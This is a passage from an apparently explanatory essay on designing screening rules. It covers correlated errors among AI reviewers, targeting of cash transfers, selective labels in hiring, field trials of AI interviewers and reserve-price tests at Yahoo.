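| All three | 48.8% | 0.8% | 36.6% | 6.4% |

A designer who requires all three approvals and assumes the reviewers' errors are independent expects to accept fewer than 1 in 100 bad applicants, but actually accepts more than 6 in 100. Adding enough reviewers would make a majority vote almost never wrong if their errors were independent, but with a correlation of 0.6, its error rate never falls below 13.9%. A majority vote of a thousand such reviewers would therefore be wrong more often than a majority vote of three independent ones.

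A correlation of 0.6 is realistic for current AI systems. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on whether claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to questions were correct. Among openly available models from different families, the average correlation was about 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones. Asking the same model several times was nearly useless, with a median correlation of 1.00. After controlling for ability and task type, Li and Hai found no clear evidence that models from the same family shared more errors on bad items than models from different families. A designer therefore cannot assume that reviewers from different companies are independent.

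Correlation can also change how many approvals the designer should require. Suppose good and bad applicants are equally common, and accepting a bad one does three times as much harm as rejecting a good one. With independent errors, the designer should require two approvals out of three. With the correlated errors in the table, requiring all three instead of two lowers the expected harm from errors by 18%, because the stricter rule still screens out some bad applicants and rejects fewer additional good ones than it would if errors were independent.

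Li and Hai tested such choices on items they had not used to estimate the correlations. Majority voting produced an average loss of 60.25 on their scale. Setting the number of approvals required according to the loss from each type of error, while assuming independence, reduced the average to 52.50. Accounting for correlations reduced it further, to 50.77. About four-fifths of the improvement therefore came from matching the rule to the losses, which requires knowing each reviewer's error rates but not their correlations. The tasks had known answers, and models may agree more or less often when they assess job applicants or borrowers.

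## Weighing wrongful exclusion against better targeting

A public agency that screens applicants will turn away some who are entitled to help and serve some who are not. Li and Hai's committees did better when the number of approvals required reflected the harm from each kind of error. An agency with a single predictor can also set its cut-off according to those harms.

### A cut-off from the costs of error

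Suppose the predictor gives an applicant a probability p of being eligible. Turning the applicant away has an expected cost of p × E, where E is the cost of an exclusion error. Serving them has an expected cost of (1 − p) × I, where I is the cost of an inclusion error. Serving is therefore better when

p > I / (I + E).

If turning away an eligible household does four times as much harm as serving an ineligible one, the agency should serve every household whose probability of being eligible is above 1/5, including many that are probably ineligible. This rule requires calibrated probabilities. If 30% of the households with a score of 0.15 are eligible, an agency that applies the cut-off to raw scores will refuse households it should serve.

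When the number of places is fixed, the agency instead fills them in order of probability. The losses from exclusion and inclusion errors then no longer affect who gets a place, as long as each is the same for every applicant, but they still determine how much harm the shortage does. Suppose places run out at a probability of 0.5, and an exclusion error has a loss of 4 and an inclusion error a loss of 1. Refusing the next applicant has an expected loss of 2, compared with 0.5 for serving them.

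*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) proves that ranking people by their probability of being in need finds the largest share of the people in need. Ranking by predicted income can give a different order. Suppose households with less than $2 a day are eligible and prediction errors follow a bell curve. One household has a predicted income of $2.20 with a standard deviation of $1, and another has a predicted income of $2.10 with a standard deviation of 10 cents. The first has a 42% chance of being eligible and the second has a 16% chance, so the household with the higher predicted income should come first.

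### Spreading a budget thinly

An agency that hands out cash can also pay more people a smaller amount. Suppose it has a budget of 100 and covers 1,000 households, 300 of them poor. It can pay every household 0.1, or pay 0.333 to each of the 300 households the predictor selects, but the predictor will miss some of the poor.

Suppose welfare is the sum of the square roots of poor households' transfers, so each extra unit of money helps a household less than the one before. Paying everyone then gives welfare of 300 × √0.1 = 94.9. Targeting that reaches a share r of the poor gives 300r × √0.333 = 173.2r, so it is better only if r is above about 55%. If welfare is instead the amount of money that reaches the poor, paying everyone gives 30 and targeting gives 100r. Targeting is then better if r is above 30%, the share the agency would reach by drawing 300 names at random.

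The thresholds differ because a targeted payment is 3.3 times as large as a universal one, but its square root is only 1.8 times as large. Under the square-root measure, larger payments therefore make up for fewer missed households. In general, if the agency pays a share q of all households and welfare is the transfer raised to the power k, targeting must reach more than a share qᵏ of the poor to do better than universal payments.

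The agency can also choose how many households to pay. The table assumes a predictor that finds half of the poor with 300 payments and 80% with 600.

| Households paid | Payment | Poor households paid | Welfare, square root | Welfare, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 0.100 | 300 | 94.9 | 30 |
| Top 600 | 0.167 | 240 | 98.0 | 40 |
| Top 300 | 0.333 | 150 | 86.6 | 50 |

Under the square-root measure, a mediocre predictor is worth using to exclude the 400 households least likely to be poor, but not to pick out 300.

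The 55% threshold also assumes that poor households have no other income. If each household already has an income of 1, and welfare is the square root of total income, a payment of 0.1 adds 0.049 to its welfare and a payment of 0.333 adds 0.155. The agency then has to find only about 32% of the poor. It therefore needs a more accurate predictor when its payments are large compared with what recipients already have.

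### Evidence from cash transfers

Most governments in poor countries cannot observe incomes, so many use a proxy means test, which predicts a household's consumption from visible assets such as its roof or refrigerator. In *Universal Basic Incomes versus Targeted Transfers*, Hanna and Olken (2018) tested such formulas on surveys from Indonesia and Peru, where the assets explained 53% to 66% of the variation in consumption. According to *study finds issues with universal basic income for developing countries* (2019), a summary from the basic-income network BIEN, targeting missed about 20% of the intended recipients in each country. It also paid 22% of the ineligible in Indonesia and 31% in Peru.

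Both programmes aimed at about a third of the population. With those error rates, they would pay 41% of all households in Indonesia and 47% in Peru. Under the square-root measure, they would need to find 64% and 69% of the poor, respectively, and both found 80%. Hanna and Olken conclude that targeted transfers may produce substantially higher welfare than universal ones. They also note two drawbacks of targeting: equally poor households receive different treatment, and families can lose benefits as their consumption rises.

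Togo had no up-to-date register of assets when the pandemic began. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers helped the government extend Novissi, an emergency cash programme, to the 100 poorest cantons (the country's smallest administrative units). They surveyed phone users, trained a model to predict poverty from call records, and used it to choose recipients. The money covered 29% of people in those cantons.

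*Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) later compared phone data with a proxy means test and with community meetings that picked the neediest households. It checked each method against detailed consumption surveys of about 5,000 households in southern Bangladesh. The table shows the share of the poorest people or households that each method found.

| Method | Rural Togo (29% served) | All of Togo, simulated (29% served) | Southern Bangladesh (21% served) |
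|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 30% | 29% | 21% |
| Poorest areas | 33–39% | 45–48% | 24% |
| Community meetings | – | – | 26% |
| Phone data | 47% | 50% | 32% |
| Proxy means test | – | 63% | 52% |

The figures for rural Togo are less certain than the others because the phone survey did not measure consumption. Aiken and colleagues instead used a proxy means test as the true measure of poverty, and it captured only about 48% of the variation in consumption. They also found that when the model or phone data were about 18 months old, the share of recipients who were poor fell by 10 to 14%, which cancelled most of the advantage over choosing recipients by area.

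A simple rule can do worse than a lottery. Novissi's original criterion, an informal occupation on the voter roll, would have identified only 22% of the poorest people in the rural cantons. It was poorly suited to that task because the government had chosen it to reach people in the capital whom lockdowns had put out of work.

Targeting based on phone data identified 47% of the poor in rural Togo. By the square-root measure, it would have to identify 54% to beat equal payments to all when 29% of people are paid. But Aiken and colleagues measured welfare from people's total consumption, and found that every targeting method beat equal payments if the number of recipients was well chosen. Their simulated budget of $4 million would have paid about $26 each to all 154,238 registrants, or about $89 each to 29% of them.

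For many people, signing up was a bigger obstacle than the algorithm. About 40% of registered voters in the eligible cantons tried to sign up, and 72% of those succeeded, after four attempts on average. If these steps were independent of each other and of the algorithm's errors, about 14% of poor voters would have received money. A perfect algorithm would have raised that share to 29%, while signing everyone up and keeping the same algorithm would have raised it to 47% but meant paying more people.

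Some of these barriers affected women more than men. Only 33% of rural women had a phone in the 2018–2019 survey, compared with 71% of rural men. An audit of the algorithm alone would have missed this gap, because the algorithm did not wrongly exclude women more often than men.

### When accuracy costs too much

Accurate targeting also uses money that could have gone to recipients. In Bangladesh, a proxy means test cost about $1.25 per household screened, while screening another household with phone data cost almost nothing. With a $5 million budget and 100,000 households to screen, the proxy means test would leave $229 for each recipient and phone data would leave $236. Aiken and colleagues estimated that the proxy means test would still achieve 58.5% of the welfare gain from free and perfect targeting, compared with 45.1% for phone data and 32.6% for choosing recipients at random.

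The result was reversed in Togo, with 68.1% for phone data and 65.7% for the proxy means test. Phone data was more accurate there, interviews cost about $4 per household, and a similar budget had to cover twice as many households. The Togo sample also left out people without matching phone records, which favours phone data.

When each interview cost $4, phone data did better than interviews if the budget was below $15 per household screened in the Bangladesh calculations, or below $51 in the Togo ones. Among 95 countries, 10 had social assistance budgets below $15 and 66 had budgets above $51. Most governments can therefore afford interviews, the more accurate method. However, these calculations assume new data, and interviews are often several years old by the time an agency uses them.

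### Letting people select themselves

People also know things about their own need that neither assets nor phone records show. In *Self-Targeting*, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2013) worked with Indonesia's government in 400 villages to test whether requiring an application would reveal this knowledge. In half the villages, households had to travel to a registration site and queue to take an asset test. In the rest, officials interviewed households they had picked from earlier surveys and local recommendations, and enrolled those who passed the same test.

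Recipients in the application villages consumed 21% less on average than those in the other villages, and the poorest households were twice as likely to receive benefits. Recipients would still have been poorer under the application system even if officials had interviewed everyone in the other villages, because among households that could pass the test, those that applied were poorer. The same team's *Targeting the poor* also reports lower administrative costs.

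Applying takes time that benefits nobody, like the queues discussed earlier, but here applicants lost only about half a day's work, while the benefit averaged $130 a year for six years. A household with a 40% chance of passing could expect $312 over the six years, and one with a 5% chance could expect $39. Alatas and colleagues estimate that this difference explains most of the selection, since richer households expected to fail the test and did not apply. Even a roughly accurate test can therefore improve targeting by affecting who applies.

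Making the trip longer reduced applications from rich and poor in roughly equal proportions, so it did not improve targeting. Even with the ordinary procedure, only about 60% of the very poorest applied, so an agency that relies on applications alone will miss many of the people it most wants to reach.

### Better predictions or more places

When an agency finds too few of the people in need, it can improve its predictor or serve more people. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues compare the two with a prediction-access ratio, which is the extra share of the worst-off found by adding capacity divided by the extra share found by improving the predictor. They measure the predictor by R², the share of the variation in outcomes that it explains.

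Suppose an agency wants to find the worst-off 20% of a population, and both outcomes and predictions follow bell curves. Their formula gives these results:

| Share of population served | R² | Share of the worst-off found |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 | 44% |
| 20% | 0.45 | 54% |
| 40% | 0.25 | 69% |

Adding 20 points of capacity finds about 2.4 times as many extra people as adding 0.20 to R². The agency should add capacity unless that costs more than about 2.4 times as much as improving the predictor.

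Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues prove that the ratio for small, equal changes is at least 1 in a wide range of cases, including any predictor with an R² between 0.15 and 0.85 if the agency is looking for between 3% and 50% of the population and can serve no more people than that. Better prediction has its largest relative effect when the predictor explains almost nothing, or when it explains almost everything and capacity matches the number in need. Perdomo's earlier *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023) gives the intuition that if a service helps most people, serving two of them is better than working hard to find the one it would help most.

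German employment records gave similar results. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues trained a model on people who became unemployed in 2010 and 2011, and tested it on people who did so in 2015. Its R² was 0.15, which is typical for such predictions. About 15% of jobseekers stayed unemployed for over a year. An agency that could serve a quarter of jobseekers would reach 56% of these long-term unemployed, and it would have to serve about 40% of jobseekers to reach 75% of them. A decision tree simple enough to fit on one sheet of paper reached only 1 to 8% fewer of the long-term unemployed than the model did.

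This comparison assumes that serving someone who is not in need does no harm beyond using up a place. In the bell-curve example, only about a quarter of the extra people served are among the worst-off. By the cut-off rule, serving them is worthwhile on average only if an exclusion error is at least about three times as bad as an inclusion error. That ratio is plausible for a meeting with a job adviser, but less so for an expensive training course.

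### Referring uncertain cases to people

An agency can also keep its predictor and let people decide the cases that are hard to predict. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested this in an online experiment in which participants judged whether factual statements were true. GPT-4o supplied a calibrated probability that each statement was true. Participants could search the web and earned more for accurate answers.

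In the first stage, about 1,500 participants saw the probability for every statement. When it was 50%, they were right 62% of the time, so they added something the AI lacked. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow the AI. A second stage with 2,000 new participants compared several ways of dividing the work.

| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
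| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI, in every case | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its probability | 74.9% |

Requiring a person to make every decision therefore lowered accuracy, even when that person could see the AI's answer. Referring only the uncertain cases to a person raised accuracy and reduced the time people spent by 55%. Showing people the AI's probability in those cases made no measurable difference.

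Agarwal and colleagues conclude that people fail to follow a confident AI mostly because they are overconfident in their own information. Of the statements that first-stage participants called definitely false, 29% were true. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI was undecided, although this reduced their accuracy only a little. The participants were not trained caseworkers, who might know more about their cases or be more careful, so an agency should test how its own staff use the AI's predictions before copying these cut-offs.

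The agency should also decide which cases to refer to a caseworker based on how harmful each type of error is. The experiment treated them as equally harmful. Suppose a caseworker wrongly refuses 10% of eligible applicants and wrongly accepts 10% of ineligible ones, and a review costs a fifth as much as an inclusion error. If both errors are equally harmful, the agency should refer applicants whose probability of being eligible is between 30% and 70%. If an exclusion error does four times as much harm, it should refer those between about 8% and 54%. It would then approve an applicant at 60% automatically, but have a caseworker review an applicant at 10%.

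### Appeals, second routes and partial lotteries

Referral doesn't help eligible people whom the tool confidently rejects, so they need a way to appeal. Even a perfectly calibrated tool wrongly rejects one in twenty of the applicants it rejects for having a 5% chance of being eligible.

In the example with 1,000 households, suppose the agency pays the top 300 and misses 150 poor households. Suppose also that 60% of those 150 appeal, the same share as the poorest who applied in Indonesia, and that 20% of the 550 other rejected households do too. Caseworkers with the error rates above would review 200 appeals and accept 81 poor households and 11 others. If the budget stays at 100, each payment falls from 0.333 to 0.255, but welfare under the square-root measure rises from 86.6 to 116.7. Welfare is then higher than in any row of the earlier table, unless the reviews take more than about 29%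 of the budget.

The gain depends on caseworkers having new information. Running the same model again would mostly repeat the mistake, as Li and Hai found when they asked a model the same question several times. Applicants must also know enough about the decision to challenge it. In Bangladesh, Aiken and colleagues found that most people remembered the payments but understood little about how the programmes chose recipients. People were 35 percentage points more likely to call the community meetings fair than the phone-based selection. However, the two programmes paid very different amounts at different times, and the researchers had explained almost nothing about the phone method.

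A second route to admission, like the optional report in hiring, is most useful for people on whom the main route has no data. In Togo, 15% of households had no phone in the 2018–2019 survey, so no improvement to a model of phone records would have reached them. Where the main route already covers nearly everyone, a second may add little. Aiken and colleagues replaced some of the households chosen by the proxy means test with households chosen by community meetings or phone data, and this did not identify more poor households. Communities were more likely to choose widows and widowers, so adding community selection may still be justified if the agency cares about hardships that consumption does not measure.

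Filling every place by lottery would waste most of the predictor's information. Random choice achieved only about a third of the possible welfare gain in both Bangladesh and Togo. Limiting the lottery to applicants near the cut-off loses much less. For example, if 30 applicants have probabilities of eligibility between 29% and 31%, and 10 places remain, choosing those with the highest scores would reach at most about 0.13 more eligible people, on average, than drawing lots. But if the same 30 people apply every year for five years and their scores stay the same, the same 20 would be refused every time under ranking, while only about four of the 30 would be refused all five times under a lottery.

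## Testing a screener in the field

An agency that uses a lottery to choose among applicants near its cut-off also learns how people fare when a ranking would have refused them. Most screeners produce no such evidence. A lender sees whether its borrowers repaid, and an employer sees how its hires perform, but neither sees how the applicants it rejected would have done. This is the selective-labels problem. As a result, the records show inclusion errors, as defaults and dismissals, but not exclusion errors.

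Suppose two employers each screen 1,000 applicants and hire 200.

| | Hired, succeed | Hired, fail | Rejected, would have succeeded | Rejected, would have failed | Share of suitable applicants rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First employer | 180 | 20 | 20 | 780 | 10% |
| Second employer | 180 | 20 | 320 | 480 | 64% |

With both screeners, 90% of the people hired succeed. But the first classifies 96% of applicants correctly and the second only 66%. Checking the second tool's calibration among the people hired would not reveal this difference, and retraining it on their records would not remove it, because those records leave out the 320 applicants it wrongly rejected.

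### Finding the missing outcomes

The most direct remedy is to hire a few rejected applicants at random. If each employer hires 80 of the 800 people it rejected, the first can expect 2 of them to succeed and the second 32. With 32 successes, the second employer could estimate that its screener rejects roughly 57% to 69% of suitable applicants. The second employer would also make 48 unsuitable hires, and the first would make 78 even though its screener had wrongly rejected few applicants.

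An employer can reduce the losses from admitting rejected applicants by admitting them only to the next stage, such as an interview, or by sampling more heavily near the cut-off. If it admits one in five rejected applicants near the cut-off and one in 40 of the rest, it should count each success in the first group five times and each in the second 40 times. The estimate is then right on average, but one chance success in the second group can change it a lot.

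A second remedy uses differences between reviewers. Suppose an office randomly assigns 200 applicants to a strict reviewer, who admits 40, and 200 to a lenient one, who admits 60. If 36 of the first group succeed and 45 of the second, the lenient reviewer's 20 extra admissions produced 9 more successes. About 45% of the people whom only the strict reviewer would refuse are therefore suitable. This method requires random assignment and many cases, but no extra admissions. It also assumes that the lenient reviewer would admit everyone the strict one would, and it can't estimate how many of the applicants whom both refuse are suitable.

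The third remedy is to run the screener without acting on its scores. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) did this with applicants for technology jobs in the United States. A commercial tool scored their résumés, but the researchers didn't use that score to screen anyone out. Another commercial tool and professional recruiters then separately scored 1,019 completed interviews. A year later, the researchers looked up the applicants' careers on LinkedIn and found profiles for about 80% of them. The AI interview scores were generally at least twice as predictive as the recruiters' scores or résumé measures of whether an applicant got a new job, left unemployment or held a senior post.

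Such a silent test delays any benefit from the tool until the results are in. It also solves the selective-labels problem only if outcomes are available for everyone. A lender that silently scores applicants while its old rule decides never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Avery and colleagues used LinkedIn to see whether applicants, including rejected ones, got new jobs, but a new job is a loose measure of ability. Most of the largest American companies use the same interview platform, so a high AI score might predict a new job partly because other employers rely on similar scores.

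### Hiring as exploration

Admitting applicants at random is wasteful if the employer would learn much more from some than from others. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) built a résumé screener that takes this into account. They used records from a large company recruiting for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. According to MIT Sloan, the company received nearly 90,000 applications over 40 months and rejected about 95% of them at the résumé stage, so it never learned how some 85,000 applicants would have done in an interview.

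An ordinary algorithm selects the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired if interviewed. The exploring algorithm adds a bonus for uncertainty to each prediction. Suppose the prediction is 20%, give or take 2 points, for an applicant with a familiar background, and 15%, give or take 10, for one with an unusual background. The ordinary algorithm selects the first. If the bonus equals the margin of uncertainty, the exploring algorithm scores them at 22% and 25% and selects the second. The result of the second applicant's interview improves its predictions for similar applicants, and the bonus shrinks as evidence accumulates.

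Li and colleagues simulated both algorithms on the company's past applications. To estimate how each algorithm's picks would have turned out, they gave more weight to interviewed applicants who resembled those picks.

| Who selects interviewees | Share of interviewees hired | Share of interviewees who are Black or Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Ordinary algorithm | 32% | 4.2% |
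| Exploring algorithm | 27% | 24.3% |

The algorithm with exploration led to about five fewer hires per 100 interviews than the ordinary algorithm, but 17 more than the recruiters' choices. Both algorithms also selected more women than the recruiters did.

The reweighting would mislead if recruiters had picked people for good qualities missing from the data. This seems unlikely, because they saw largely the same résumés as the algorithms and did not meet the applicants. The company had also assigned applicants to reviewers at random, so Li and colleagues could check this by comparing lenient and strict reviewers. Applicants chosen by strict reviewers did no better than those chosen by lenient ones, so the reviewers were apparently not detecting hidden quality. Among borderline applicants, those the exploring algorithm scored highly were more likely to be hired.

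The main weakness is the outcome measure, "hired", which means that the company made an offer and the applicant accepted. An algorithm trained on it also learns any mistakes the interviewers make. Job ratings and promotions were available for only a small subset of hires. In that subset, both algorithms' scores were more closely related to performance than those of a model trained to imitate the recruiters.

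Exploration may be more valuable when the applicant pool is changing, for instance because applicants have started to write their applications with AI. In an extension, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020) simulated changes in applicants' quality and found that algorithms that explored learned about these changes more effectively.

### A trial of AI interviewers

The largest trial of AI in hiring tested a tool that collects information and left the decisions to people. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, worked with a recruitment company filling entry-level customer-service jobs in the Philippines. The company received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025, of which 67,056 were eligible. The researchers randomly assigned 40,103 of these to an interview with an AI voice agent, 13,557 to a human interviewer, and 13,396 to a choice between the two. In every group, a human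 recruiter reviewed the interview and the applicant's test scores, then decided whether to make an offer.

| Share of all applicants assigned | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after one month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

For every 10,000 applicants, the AI interviews led to 103 more offers and 80 more people still at work after a month. Recruiters who lowered their standards would also make more offers, but that does not look like the reason for the increase, because 80 out of 103 is well above the 53% of offers that led to a month's employment with human interviewers.

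The gain in retention came from who received an offer and who turned up, not from people staying longer. Among those who started work, about 82% in both groups were still employed a month later. The trial's 6% gain applied to everyone who had accepted an offer, although Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* describes it as a gain among people who had accepted an offer and started work.

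Jabarian and Henkel attribute the higher offer rate to better information. Half of the AI interviews covered at least 10 of the 14 possible topics, compared with a quarter of the human ones. But recruiters in the human group judged interviews they had held themselves, while those in the AI group judged recordings and transcripts of interviews they knew an AI had conducted. Part of the difference in offer rates may come from separating interviewing from judging, which an employer could do without AI.

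Some results were unfavourable. About 5% of applicants in the AI interviews refused to continue with an AI, and technical failures affected another 7%. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters needed about twice as long to review the AI interviews. When applicants could choose, 78% picked the AI, but they had lower test scores than those who picked a person.

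The trial provides much less evidence about the quality of the hires than its size suggests. The 2025 analysis could link only 4,160 applications, 6% of those randomised, to employment records. In a revised version, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report no decline in productivity. However, Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, point out that only some hires had performance records, and that the three productivity measures covered different sets of workers and months. The productivity finding makes a large fall less likely, but it cannot establish that the two groups of hires were equally good. The trial also cannot show how many suitable people the recruiters rejected, because nobody hired a sample of the rejected applicants.

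### Better shortlists and the people who drop out

In *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (earlier called *Better Together*), Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments to test whether AI interviews help recruiters choose finalists. Two of the four authors work at micro1, the platform that sells the interviews. In both experiments, a hiring manager interviewed the finalists and passed or failed each one without knowing how recruiters had chosen them.

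The first experiment isolated the value of the information. Of 4,323 applicants for four technical jobs, 1,108 completed an AI interview. The researchers randomly assigned these candidates either to recruiters who saw only résumés and résumé scores or to recruiters who also saw a report on the interview. Among the finalists, 29% passed in the first group and 46% in the second, a difference of 17.5 percentage points. With only 140 finalists, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 34 points.

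This design partly avoids the selective-labels problem. Random assignment made the two pools similar, and the shortlists were of similar size, so the group that shortlisted more good candidates must have missed fewer. The experiment still cannot show how many good candidates either group missed.

The second experiment used the interview in a real application process for a junior engineering job. Of 34,493 applicants, 25,536 were invited to an AI interview and the rest went straight to a recruiter. Recruiters chose 35 finalists from each group. Nineteen passed in the AI group and 12 in the other, so the reported advantage of 20 percentage points is a difference of seven people. Randomly reshuffling the group labels would produce a difference at least this large about 15% of the time. Adjusting for candidates' characteristics raises the estimate to 26 points and lowers that probability to 3%.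 Recruiters also had a larger pool to choose from in the AI group, which Aka and colleagues estimate could account for up to 4.5 points.

Three-quarters of the invited applicants never completed the interview. Recruiters could still have shortlisted them, but in practice did not. Dropping out was only weakly related to résumé quality and, after the researchers controlled for résumé quality, was unrelated to an applicant's predicted chance of passing. Requiring the interview therefore probably excluded many capable people. Five months later, 16% of the dropouts reported a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 21% of those who completed the interview and failed it. This suggests that the people who completed it were looking harder for work.

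Aka and colleagues also estimate that the interview saved recruiters 78 hours, worth about $4,300, but took applicants about 4,170 hours. If an hour of an applicant's time is worth more than about $1, the applicants lost more than the employer saved in wages. Better finalists might make up for that loss, but the experiments did not measure job performance.

Avery and colleagues show how much a trial can miss by starting with completed interviews. They randomly assigned applicants to different next steps:

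| Next step | Share of applicants who continued | Share among those with a degree |
|---|---|---|
| Click a link to confirm interest | 85% | 87% |
| Live online interview | 68% | 67% |
| Recorded interview, with no interviewer present | 40% | 41% |

Recorded interviews put off highly qualified applicants about as often as others. It made little difference whether AI or people would assess the recording. Completion was 3 points lower with AI, which could be due to chance. In a separate experiment, participants expected recorded interviews to be less fair and to involve more competitors.

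Women were 5 points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview, although the two had been equally likely to confirm their interest. But among applicants who completed one, shortlists based on AI scores contained over 10 points more women than shortlists based on recruiters' scores. An audit of the scores alone would have found that the technology favoured women, but would have missed that women were more likely to drop out before being scored.

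### Reserve prices at Yahoo

Auction designers have less trouble with selective labels, because they can often see losing bids. *Reserve Prices in Internet Advertising Auctions* (Michael Ostrovsky and Michael Schwarz, 2011) describes a large test of reserve prices that Yahoo ran in its search advertising auctions in 2008. Advertisers bid for places beside the results for a keyword and paid when someone clicked. Before the test, Yahoo used a reserve price of 10 cents for nearly every keyword.

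Ostrovsky and Schwarz used past bids to estimate the distribution of advertisers' values for each keyword, then used Myerson's theory to calculate the best reserve price. They made predictions about each keyword's market, not individual bidders. Yahoo applied new reserves, set cautiously between 10 cents and the calculated price, to about 95% of more than 460,000 keywords and left the rest unchanged for comparison. Revenue increased, mainly on keywords that people searched for often and those whose calculated reserve was well above 10 cents.

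The experiment is good evidence that a reserve based on estimated values can raise revenue in real auctions, but such a reserve can still lower welfare, as in the earlier two-bidder example.

Google has since moved its main exchange for display advertisements to first-price auctions, in 2019, and the length of a test matters more in that format. Suppose two bidders with values uniform between 0 and 1 each bid half their value, and the seller introduces a reserve of 1/2. Until the bidders adjust, no bid exceeds 1/2, and revenue falls from 0.333 to practically nothing. After they adjust, it rises to 0.417, a quarter more than without the reserve. A seller who stopped the test after a day would therefore abandon a profitable reserve.

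### What a trial should record

The designer should average revenue over everyone assigned to each rule, including people who dropped out or were excluded. An average over participants alone can rise simply because the rule drives away the least profitable ones. An employer would similarly take the value of all hires, minus the costs of recruiting them, and divide it by the number of applicants assigned to the rule. The trial should last long enough to measure the hires' work, not just whether an interviewer liked them.

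To measure welfare, the designer also has to estimate what agents gain and separate new value from transfers. This is harder when one agent's outcome affects another's. The recruitment company in the Philippines had a steady supply of vacancies, so an offer to one applicant rarely took a job from another. With a fixed number of posts, offers to the AI group might have replaced offers to the human group, and the same comparison would have overstated the benefit. In such cases it is better to randomise whole job postings or local markets and compare totals.

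A field test needs to report exclusions separately for each group and stage, from invitation to final decision. It also needs to oversample small groups. If only 20 of the 80 people admitted at random in the opening example came from a minority group, the estimated share of suitable people among that group's rejected applicants would have a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. With 40 people, the margin would be about 15 points.

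Participating requires time, travel, preparation and fees from agents who lose or drop out as well as from those who win. Public agencies also have reason to count these burdens, because in the trials of cash transfers the application process determined who received help as much as the formula did. Few applicants will report these burdens unprompted, but application software can record time spent, and a short survey of people who abandon the process can cover the rest.

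Finally, the designer should announce the rule, keep some markets under the old one for comparison, and continue measuring after agents have had time to learn the new rule. Early results can mislead in either direction. They make a good reserve look disastrous in the first-price example, and a loss-making pricing system look profitable in the earlier repeat-purchase example. Repeating the random admissions at intervals would also show whether the screener's exclusion errors grow as applicants adapt.
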